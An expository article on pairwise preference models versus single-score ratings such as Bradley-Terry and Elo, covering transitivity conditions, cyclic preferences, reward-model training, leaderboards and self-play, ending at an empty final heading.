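# Pairwise preference functions and intransitive preferences

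## Single scores and pairwise preference functions

A pairwise preference function takes two options and returns the probability that the first beats the second in a contest, or that a person choosing between them picks the first. Statisticians, chess federations and developers of language models more often use a simpler method, giving each option a single score and calculating the probability from the difference between two scores. The two approaches often give similar results, but they can differ greatly when preferences are intransitive, so that a beats b and b beats c, yet a does not beat c.

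Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cycle, a set of options in which each beats the next more than half the time and the last beats the first. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. No scores for the three throws can make the higher score win every pairing. Paper would need a higher score than rock, and rock a higher score than scissors, which would put paper above scissors even though scissors beats paper. A pairwise function can represent the cycle because it can hold a separate entry for each pairing.

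### Comparisons and log-odds

Both approaches use comparisons between two options, in which one option wins or the two draw. A draw usually counts as half a win for each. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, mentions beverages, typewriter ribbons, lotteries and moral values among the things that people have compared in this way, and adds that judges find it easier to compare two items than to rank a whole list.

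Write P(a over b) for the probability that a comes out ahead of b. One of the two has to win, so

P(a over b) + P(b over a) = 1.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), are often easier to work with. If a beats b 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. The probability that b beats a is then 25%, and the log-odds are −1.10. Swapping the two options therefore changes only the sign. An even match has log-odds of zero. The table below shows the log-odds for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the usual winner of each pairing wins only 75% of the time (a certain win would have infinite log-odds). Each entry gives the log-odds that the row beats the column.

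| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| Paper | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Scissors | −1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Each number above the diagonal appears below it with the opposite sign, which makes the table skew-symmetric. The rules of probability place no other constraint on a pairwise preference function, so with n options, the n(n−1)/2 numbers above the diagonal can each take any value.

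Chess results and human choices both fit into such a table, but the entries mean different things. A chess result records who won, while a choice records a judgement, and there may be no further fact about which option was better. The sources of randomness also differ. If a chess player wins 70% of games against some opponent, the results presumably vary because both players have good and bad days. If 70% of survey answers favour a over b, each respondent may be wavering, or 70% of them may firmly prefer a while the rest firmly prefer b. The psychologist Louis Thurstone noticed this problem in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He was willing to apply a theory of one observer's fluctuating judgements to a group, but only if the group was not "split in some curious way".

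### Turning scores into probabilities

Thurstone's theory is one of the two classical ways to turn scores into probabilities. When a judge compares two samples of handwriting, for example, each sample makes a slightly different impression every time the judge looks at it. The impressions of each sample follow a bell curve around a typical value, and the judge picks the sample that makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, all samples have the same spread, so the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two typical values.

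The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the other model in 1928, for chess. Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where not everybody meets everybody equally often, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. As Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recounts, the paper then sat almost unnoticed. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, and it carries their names. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength π and sets

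P(a over b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)).

An option of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Taking logarithms, with the score s = ln π, turns the ratio into a subtraction:

log-odds of a over b = s(a) − s(b).

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference back to a probability. Thurstone's model has the same form but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

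Cattelan applies Thurstone's model to a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. With Stockholm's score set to 0, the model gives London 0.98 and Paris 0.56, which implies that a student prefers London to Paris with probability 0.66. In the data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided students evenly also gives London 66%. Slightly more students chose St. Gallen over Barcelona than the reverse (144 against 134), but Barcelona gets the marginally higher score because it did better against Milan and Stockholm. A gap this small may well be due to chance, but it illustrates how a score combines an option's results against all the others.

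Setting Stockholm's score to 0 was arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether an option is good in absolute terms. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

### Updating after each game

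Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, turned the idea into a running calculation. The rule in Elo (1978), *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, is

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The constant K controls how fast ratings move.

Suppose two established adult players are rated 1700 and 1600. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, convert a 100-point gap into an expected score of 0.64 for the stronger player and 0.36 for the weaker, and set K at 20 for players at this level. If the weaker player wins, they gain 20 × (1 − 0.36) = 12.8 points, and the stronger player loses 20 × 0.64 = 12.8. The gap shrinks to about 74 points, and the stronger player's expected score against the same opponent drops to roughly 0.60. If the stronger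 player wins instead, they gain only 7.2 points, and the weaker player loses the same amount.

Elo used the bell curve, as Thurstone did, and FIDE's conversion table still follows it. Computer scientists generally use the logistic version, in which a lead of d points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Both curves give 0.64 for a 100-point lead; for a 400-point lead, the bell curve gives 0.92 and the logistic curve 0.91. In the logistic version, an Elo rating is a Bradley-Terry score in different units.

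### Fitting scores to data

When all the results are already in hand, there is no need to go game by game. The usual method is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed results would have been most probable. For two players it is trivial. If a won three games out of four, the best fit makes a three times as strong as b. With more players the scores depend on one another, and Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets out the calculation. Multiply together the model's probabilities for all the games, take the logarithm, and look for the point where no small change to any strength improves the total. At that point each player's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts against the opponents that player faced:

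wins of a = sum over opponents b of (games between a and b) × π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)).

No general formula solves these equations directly, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts the strengths repeatedly until they barely change. Zermelo gave a procedure for this, and Newman later rearranged the equations to reach the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

The best-fitting strengths exist and are unique only if every player can be linked to every other by a chain in which each player has beaten the next. No such chain can lead to a player who has never lost, and that player's best-fitting strength is infinite. Newman keeps every score finite by adding a mild prior assumption about strengths.

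Developers of language models fit the same formula to text. People read a prompt with two answers to it and mark the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a number r. Training lowers the average, over all marked pairs, of

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

and this is maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model with answers in the place of players. If the network gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, it predicts the human choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the two numbers reversed the loss is 1.31, and training moves them towards the right order. OpenAI researchers used this loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where the difference between two rewards stands for the log-odds of a labeler's preference. The missing zero point turns up here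 as well: they shifted all rewards so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still presents this as the standard procedure. It also covers direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry loss.

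Answers are harder to rate than players in that each answer typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a service that ranks whole chatbots by human votes. In the data the paper cites, 130 chatbots had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A single comparison is not enough to estimate an answer's score on its own, so the network has to learn how features of the text predict the score. This also lets it score answers that no one has compared yet.

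### Why single scores are the default

All these methods apply a function s to each option separately, then compare a and b by the difference s(a) − s(b). A general pairwise function g(a, b) takes both options together and need only satisfy g(b, a) = −g(a, b). The difference s(a) − s(b) meets that condition, so scores are a special case of pairwise functions. Scores cannot represent effects that depend on the particular pairing, such as a tennis serve that troubles only one opponent. Rating several skills and then adding them up does not help. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) observe in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, a weighted sum of skills is again a single number, so the model reduces to ordinary Elo.

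People accept the restriction because single scores have practical advantages. Scores put all options in order, and contest organisers usually want a ranking. They also give language model training a definite target, the highest score. Finally, they leave few numbers to estimate. For 130 chatbots, there are 130 scores, one of which can be set arbitrarily, compared with 8,385 separate pairings.

Perhaps most usefully, scores can give predictions for options that have never been compared, a need Elo identified at the outset. The chess data in Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, cover about 185,000 players with about 125 games each. These players have played nearly 12 million games, but they form about 17 billion possible pairs, so fewer than one pair in a thousand can have played. A table with a separate entry for each pair would therefore have no data for almost all of its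 entries.

Tang and colleagues also had several systems predict each next game in eight datasets. They scored the predictions with the same logarithmic loss, on which a coin flip gets 0.693 and lower is better. For professional tennis, Elo scored 0.624, a richer system that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles scored 0.637, and using each pair's past win rate scored 0.682. Elo did better than the other two even though a statistical test rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets. (The rejection does not establish cycles, since preferences can be transitive and still not follow that formula.) Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's better score to sparse data. They think that with few games per player, the errors a flexible model makes while it is still learning outweigh the errors built into a simple one. The richer system did better than Elo on the card game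 Hearthstone, where the data had just 27 competitors and more than 4,600 games for each. It scored 0.685 and the past win rates did about as well, against 0.690 for Elo.

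## What transitivity requires, from weak to strong

A table of win probabilities can be free of cycles and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Several conditions lie between these two, each stricter than the one before. They differ in what they require of A's win rate against C when, for example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
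| No cycle | at least 50% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Additivity (Bradley-Terry, Elo) | exactly 77.8% |

Say that one option beats another if it is chosen over the other more than half the time. If A beats B and B beats C, then C must not beat A, or the three form a cycle. In larger sets, checking every group of three options is enough to rule out cycles, provided no pair is exactly even. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

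Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. It differs from the absence of cycles only when there are exact ties, a boundary case that matters in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026). Suppose A beats B, B beats C 70% of the time, and A and C tie at exactly 50%. There is no cycle, but the weak condition fails. C does at least as well as A, and A beats B, so C should win at least half its comparisons with B, but it wins only 30%.

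Moderate transitivity raises the minimum to the smaller of the two given rates, here 60%, and strong transitivity raises it to the larger, 70%. Put more intuitively, strong transitivity means that if A ranks above B, then A does at least as well as B against every opponent.

Under additivity, the probabilities for A over B and B over C determine the probability for A over C exactly. The log-odds of A over C must equal the sum of the other two log-odds, so the odds multiply. Odds of 1.5 for A over B and 2.33 for B over C give 3.5 for A over C, or 77.8%. Thurstone's model adds z-scores instead of log-odds and gives 78.2%.

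Authors do not always say which condition they mean by "transitive". *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) uses "stochastic transitivity" for the strong condition. Its estimate that over 70% of triplets in the video game StarCraft II violate stochastic transitivity therefore does not mean that over 70% are cycles.

### What each condition assumes about choices

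*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) matches each of the three stochastic conditions to a model of how people choose. Strong transitivity holds exactly when every option has a position on a single scale and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two positions, rising with the first option's position and falling with the second's. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which this probability is a logistic function of the difference between the positions.

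The weaker conditions allow for some pairs being harder to compare than others. The probability then rises with

(u(a) − u(b)) / c(a, b),

where u is an option's value and c is the difficulty of comparing that particular pair. Si gives the example of someone buying a laptop. Two models that differ only in colour are easy to compare. Two from different brands, with different operating systems, speeds and storage, are hard to compare, so the choice comes closer to a coin flip even if one of them is clearly better.

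If c can be any positive number for each pair, the model is equivalent to weak transitivity. It is equivalent to moderate transitivity if c behaves like a distance, so that comparing A with C is never harder than the other two comparisons added together. The difference in value between A and C is the sum of the two smaller differences, and the difficulty is at most the sum of the two difficulties. The ratio therefore cannot fall below the smaller of the other two ratios, which is where the 60% comes from. (When the two given rates differ, the ratio in fact ends up slightly above the smaller one, and Si defines the moderate condition that way.)

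Real choices often violate strong transitivity without being close to cyclic. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair, but the moderate and weak conditions both hold.

One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. Another is that the figures pool people with different tastes. Si shows that the following mixture reproduces all three percentages, even though everyone in it has a fixed ranking and never wavers:

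| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Differences in taste cannot explain every pattern. If everyone in a group has a fixed ranking, and 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at least 80% hold both preferences and must prefer A to C, so the share who prefer A to C could not be only 60%. But Si finds that differences in taste are enough to explain the failures of strong transitivity in the snack data and in a second experiment on judging how similar images look.

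A person can also break the strong condition and still be rational. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) counts a person whose choices are all between two options at a time as maximally rational if those choices are moderately transitive.

### A transitive game that Elo misranks

In a contest, a failure of additivity can put the players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 has a slight edge over both others, while player 2 crushes player 3. With an edge of 55% and a crushing rate of 95%, the win rates are:

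| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

There is no cycle, and the true order is 1, 2, 3. But additivity would require player 1 to win 95.9% of games against player 3, and player 1 actually wins 55%.

When every pair plays equally often, a higher Elo rating always means more predicted wins. The best-fitting ratings make each player's predicted wins equal their actual wins, so they rank the players in the order of the totals in the last column. Tang and colleagues prove this for balanced schedules in general. Player 2 comes first, about 77 points ahead of player 1. The fitted model gives player 1 a 39% chance against player 2, but the true figure is 55%, and its other two predictions are also off by 16 percentage points. More games would not remove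 these errors, which remain even when the model is fitted to the exact probabilities. With player 1's win rate still at 55%, Elo puts player 2 first whenever player 2 beats player 3 more than 65% of the time, so this ranking does not require a rate as extreme as 95%.

Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on its purpose. Player 2 would collect the most points in a round-robin tournament, but the ranking is wrong as a forecast of the next game between players 1 and 2.

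Under balanced play, strong transitivity ensures that a higher-ranked player cannot have a lower total, because that player does at least as well against every opponent. This guarantee depends on balanced play. Tang and colleagues show that with arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can misrank players even when their results are strongly transitive.

### Adding a consistency score

Bertrand and colleagues repair the problem by giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v:

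log-odds of a over b = v(a) × v(b) × (u(a) − u(b)).

As long as every v is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and the players' consistencies determine by how much. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while low consistency moves all of a player's win probabilities towards 50%. The formula reduces to Elo if every v equals 1. It also has the form of Si's model for weak transitivity, with 1/(v(a) × v(b)) as the difficulty of the comparison.

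The following values, which are not the only ones that work, reproduce the three-player game:

| | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 | 1.19 | 2.47 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

For player 1 against player 2, the log-odds are 0.10 × 2.47 × 0.82, or about 0.20, which gives 55%. Player 1 is now the strongest, and its very low consistency accounts for its narrow wins. The perfect fit is unsurprising, since the model has six parameters to match three probabilities. With many players, there are far more pairings than parameters, so the formula restricts which sets of probabilities the model can match.

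Bertrand and colleagues also give a way to update both numbers after each game. Strength changes much like an Elo rating. Consistency rises when a player beats a weaker opponent and falls when the player loses to one.

A different approach is to rate players by order alone. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that a game without exact ties is transitive if and only if the players can have ratings under which the higher-rated player wins more than half the time in every pairing. Ordinary Elo finds such ratings when the margins of victory are similar, but a few very large margins can throw it off. Their "hyperbolic Elo" therefore compresses the margins before fitting. Let x = 2p − 1, so that a 55% win rate is a margin of 0.10 and a 95% win rate a margin of 0.90, and replace each x by

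tanh(βx)/β,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out as x grows, and a larger β compresses more. With β = 10, the two margins become 0.076 and 0.100, equivalent to win rates of 53.8% and 55%. Player 1's total is now 1.08 and player 2's is 1.01, so Elo ranks them correctly.

Vadori and Savani also show that the strength-and-consistency method can itself get the order wrong in larger games. But their own method counts a 55% pairing for nearly as much as a 95% one, so its ranking depends on knowing who is ahead in the closest pairings, where the leader is hardest to identify in practice.

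### Strongly transitive tables that no single score fits

Strong transitivity guarantees that a single score per option can put the options in the right order, but those scores may still give the wrong probabilities. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that some strongly transitive tables are at least a fixed distance from every one-score model, whatever curve the model uses to turn score differences into probabilities.

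They illustrate this with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it leads by at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise the buyer chooses by comfort, with some randomness. The resulting choice probabilities are:

| | Over car 2 | Over car 3 | Over car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
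| Car 2 | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 3 | – | – | 62.5% |

Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4 (75% against 62.5%), so in any one-score model

s(1) − s(2) > s(3) − s(4).

Adding s(2) − s(3) to both sides gives

s(1) − s(3) > s(2) − s(4).

Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the actual figures are 87.5% and 100%. Whatever scores and curve the model uses, it must miss at least one of these four probabilities by 6 percentage points or more.

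That error is modest, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the full table would still rank the cars correctly. The result matters because the error does not go away as the number of options grows. When Shah and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model to larger tables of this kind, its average error levelled off, while the error of a method that does not assume scores kept falling.

Strong transitivity is still a useful assumption for estimating a table from limited data. With n options and one comparison per pair, Shah and colleagues prove that the average squared error can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, nearly as fast as for one-score models. Their method requires searching through all possible orderings, which is impractical for large n, and the faster methods they study do not match its accuracy on every strongly transitive table. Under the moderate or weak condition, no method can guarantee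 that the error shrinks at all, because a large share of the entries can lie anywhere between 50% and 100% independently of one another. Results for one pair may therefore be no help in estimating another.

### Telling intransitivity from noise

Observed results can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities do not. Suppose the true rates are 60%, 70% and 77.8%, so that additivity holds. If each pair plays once, the three results will form a cycle 19% of the time. For three evenly matched players the figure is 25%, and a longer series does not reduce it, because each player still has a 50% chance of winning any series with an odd number of games. Ten evenly matched players make up 120 groups of three, of which about 30 would look cyclic by chance.

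Indifference causes similar confusion. A person may be unable to taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar in a drink, or between 8 and 9, but still prefer 9 to 7. This breaks weak transitivity but is not a cycle, because the person is indifferent between the 8-gram drink and each of the others. If the experimenter requires a choice for every pair, arbitrary guesses can produce an apparent cycle.

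Letting people answer "no preference" avoids this. In the Vienna survey of universities, Cattelan treats that answer as a third outcome, which occurs when the difference a student feels between two universities is below a threshold. The fitted threshold implies that about 12% of students would express no preference between two equally attractive universities. The universities' scores barely change.

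More data helps when the true rates are not exactly even, but a lot is needed. The usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, and with few observations they will seldom reject it. As Toyoda points out, failing to reject transitivity is not evidence that it holds. Toyoda's test instead takes a violation of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results in every group of three are far enough from the nearest intransitive pattern. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 55% of the time, typical results would pass this test at the 5% level only after about 420 comparisons per pair, or about 105 if each rate is 60%.

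Exact ties are particularly difficult to handle. In Toyoda's simulations with two tied pairs, an earlier test designed for tables without ties wrongly classified the options as transitive far more than 5% of the time, and its error rate grew with the amount of data. The error rate of Toyoda's own test stayed close to 5%.

Few datasets come close to these numbers for every pair, and many have no results for most pairs. Toyoda's test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and extending it to sparse data is still an open problem. Bertrand and colleagues found online chess results to be fully transitive only when they restricted the data to pairs of players who had played each other more than 80 times.

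A poor Bradley-Terry fit therefore does not by itself show a cycle. Differences in consistency could make the model fail a statistical test, and so could changes in players' skill over time, which Tang and colleagues found in their data. To establish a cycle, researchers need a set of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, with enough comparisons of each of those pairs to rule out chance.

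## What a single score predicts when preferences form a cycle

Suppose that rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often and that the usual winner always wins. Each then wins half its games, so Bradley-Terry and Elo give all three the same score and forecast 50% for every pairing. These forecasts are no better than chance, even though someone who had seen one game of each pairing could predict every later result.

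Playing more games does not help Elo predict the results of a cycle. Over a batch of games, Elo's adjustments to a player's rating cancel when the player's actual and expected totals agree. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings are at a stationary point exactly when this holds for every player, as it does for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. If rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings, rock's expected total from one game against each opponent is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Its actual total is 0 + 1 = 1, or on average 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 if the usual winner wins only 75% of the time. The same is true of paper and scissors, so the adjustments cancel and the three ratings stay equal.

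### Different tables with the same ratings

Under a balanced schedule, the stationarity condition depends only on each player's total, and many tables share the same totals. If, in any table for A, B and C, A's win rate against B, B's against C, and C's against A all rise by the same amount, each player gains that amount in one pairing and loses it in the other. The totals stay the same, so the ratings do too. The three tables below differ only in this way.

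| | Ranked | Cycle | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| B over C | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| A over C | 59.9% | 39.9% | 89.9% |

In all three situations, A averages 1.149 wins when it plays each opponent once, B averages 1 and C averages 0.851. Elo therefore puts A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C in each, and its forecasts are those in the first column. These forecasts are exactly right for the first table, which satisfies additivity. In the second table C beats A, and in the third B beats A and C beats B, but neither cycle changes the ratings. Distinguishing the three situations requires the separate results for each pair.

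The number of independent ways the table can vary without changing any rating grows quickly with the number of players. For 130 chatbots, the table has 8,385 pairings and the totals fix 129 independent numbers, which leaves 8,256 independent ways to vary.

### At most two comparisons out of three

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whichever option a ranking puts first loses to one of the other two, so every ranking gets at least one comparison wrong. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB get two comparisons right, and the other three orders get only one right.

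In a three-way cycle, any ranking places the favourite below its opponent in at least one pairing. If the favourite wins 75% of the time and all pairings are equally common, the best ranking predicts the winner in (75 + 75 + 25)/3, or about 58%, of games. A pairwise function that has the right favourite for each pairing predicts the winner in 75% of games.

Scores fitted to match the totals can fall short of even this limit, because the fit does not maximise the number of comparisons predicted correctly. When Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo to eight Go programs, the ratings predicted the right favourite in only one of the three pairings among Zen and two versions of AlphaGo.

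### When the schedule decides the ranking

When some pairs play more games than others, the scores in a perfect cycle are no longer equal. Suppose rock and scissors play 10 games while the other two pairs play 5 each, and the usual winner always wins. Rock wins 10 of its 15 games, paper 5 of 10, and scissors 5 of 15. The best-fitting scores are about +0.42 for rock, 0 for paper and −0.42 for scissors.

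| Pairing | Games | Winner of every game | Model's forecast for that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and scissors | 10 | Rock | 70% |
| Paper and rock | 5 | Paper | 40% |
| Scissors and paper | 5 | Scissors | 40% |

The model gives rock a 60% chance of beating paper, although rock always loses to paper. Rock's predicted wins still add up to 10 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.60 = 10, the number of games it won. They match because the model underestimates rock's wins against scissors by as much as it overestimates its wins against paper.

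Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) use this kind of schedule in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* to show how a tournament can produce an "illusory ranking". The winner of the most common pairing ranks first. If paper and rock had played the 10 games instead, paper would have ranked first and rock last.

Testing the model on new games from the uneven schedule used for fitting, a standard check, could fail to reveal the problem because the model would look mildly useful. Its average logarithmic loss on that schedule is 0.642, better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. With equal numbers of each pairing, the loss is 0.736, worse than a coin flip.

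Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to link all the players. Such a schedule contains no loops, so the ratings can exactly match the log-odds of every pairing that is played, and the forecast for any other pairing is the sum of the log-odds along the path between the two players.

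In the 75% version of rock-paper-scissors, suppose scissors plays both rock and paper, but rock and paper never play each other. Rock's score is then 1.10 above that of scissors, which is 1.10 above that of paper. The model therefore gives rock a 90% chance of beating paper, but the true chance is 25%. If instead rock plays both scissors and paper, but scissors and paper never play each other, paper ranks first and rock second.

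Errors this large can occur without a cycle. Tang and colleagues give a strongly transitive example with five players whose pairings form a single chain. The fitted scores predict that player 3 beats player 2 about 98% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

### Adding copies of an opponent

A player's rating also depends on how many similar opponents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues consider three players in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding a copy of C gives B two opponents it usually beats and A two it usually loses to. Balduzzi and colleagues report that B rises to +63 and A falls to −63; solving the stationarity condition exactly gives about ±72. With the exact ratings, Elo gives B a 70% chance of beating A, although A still beats B 90% of the time.

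The effect grows with the number of copies. With ten copies of C, B's rating would be about +257 and A's about −257, and Elo would give B a 95% chance against A, even though neither agent has changed. Adding copies works like an uneven schedule because A and B play more games against C.

Copies can distort forecasts in a transitive game too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each, the best-fitting scores give A a 78% chance against C. Lanctot and colleagues report that this drops to 63% with ten copies of B. The many narrow results involving B outweigh the one-sided results between A and C.

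Plain averages over a set of tasks have the same weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a near-duplicate of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

Someone could exploit this on a public leaderboard. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that anyone can submit any prompt to Chatbot Arena any number of times. A person could therefore raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts on which it does well, even if the model is weaker overall.

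### Matchmaking and choosing between agents

In a cycle, a game between two players with equal ratings can be completely one-sided, as with paper against rock. Organisers who pair players with similar ratings, as they often do, may therefore not get the even game they expect. Pairing this way also leaves out games between players with very different ratings, which are the games that ratings forecast best. When two ratings are close, the forecast is near 50%, and most of the possible improvement would come from knowing how those two players fare against each other in particular.

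Real schedules are far from balanced. Tang and colleagues found that the correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.40 in online chess and 0.57 in Scrabble. Most of the chess games were between players within 20 percentile points of each other. If the log-odds are not additive, these ratings partly depend on who played whom.

Pairing players by current rating adds a feedback loop, because the ratings determine who plays whom, which in turn affects the ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that under a fixed schedule linking all the players, exactly one set of ratings exists at which no player's rating is expected to change. Their proof does not cover schedules that keep adapting to the ratings, and they cite a study in which ratings under such schedules sometimes failed to converge.

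Choosing the agent with the highest rating carries a similar risk. In the uneven schedule above, that agent is rock, which is a bad choice if the next opponent is paper. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a pentathlon in which agent C beats each of its two rivals in most events, while agent A beats only one of its own. Elo still rates A and C equally because A's bigger win over the third agent makes up for its loss to C.

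Some developers automate the choice with population-based training, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that using Elo to decide which are stronger can cause problems, because copying an agent raises the ratings of those that beat it. In their three-agent cycle, copying C would raise B's rating, copying B would raise A's, and copying A would raise C's again. Selection could then favor each agent in turn without producing a better one.

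### Training against the latest version

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this works when a single score describes the game. Any change that helps against one opponent then helps against all of them. The agent also learns most from an opponent of similar strength, because under Elo's formula a small gain in strength raises its win probability p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 in an even match but only 0.0475 when the agent wins 95% of the time. Self-play keeps the opponent's level close to the agent's, and it has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

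The method assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. In a blog post quoted by the news site Inverse, DeepMind researchers described this as an agent "chasing its tail".

Elo can make such a cycle look like steady progress. Suppose each version beats the one before it 75% of the time, and a developer rates the versions only from games between consecutive versions. Each version is then rated about 191 points above its predecessor. After three rounds of training, the agent is playing rock again, but its rating is about 573 points higher than the original rock player's, so Elo would give it a 96% chance against an identical opponent. Testing each new version against much older ones would reveal the mistake.

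Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues compared self-play with three alternatives that keep all earlier agents and train new ones against mixtures of them. They used two highly cyclic games, Colonel Blotto and differentiable Lotto. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area takes it, and whoever takes more areas wins. Differentiable Lotto is a related game in which players place resources near customers. Self-play did worst in both games for the same number of training steps.

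Part of the gap arose because the comparison pitted self-play's final agent against whole populations. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives. The agents that self-play produces can therefore be useful as a group even if the last one is no better than the first.

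The usual remedies therefore keep old versions of the agent as opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, which trains against an equal mixture of all previous versions. An agent that switches to scissors still meets rock, so it cannot forget how to deal with rock. But the agent also plays many games against opponents that are now far too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play favours opponents of about the agent's own level, for example by weighting each one by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of winning. The agent then meets an evenly matched opponent about five times as often as one it beats 95% of the time.

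Google DeepMind (2019) trained a league of agents for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. The main agents tried to beat all the others, while "exploiter" agents focused on exposing the main agents' flaws.

### Scores as averages against a stated field

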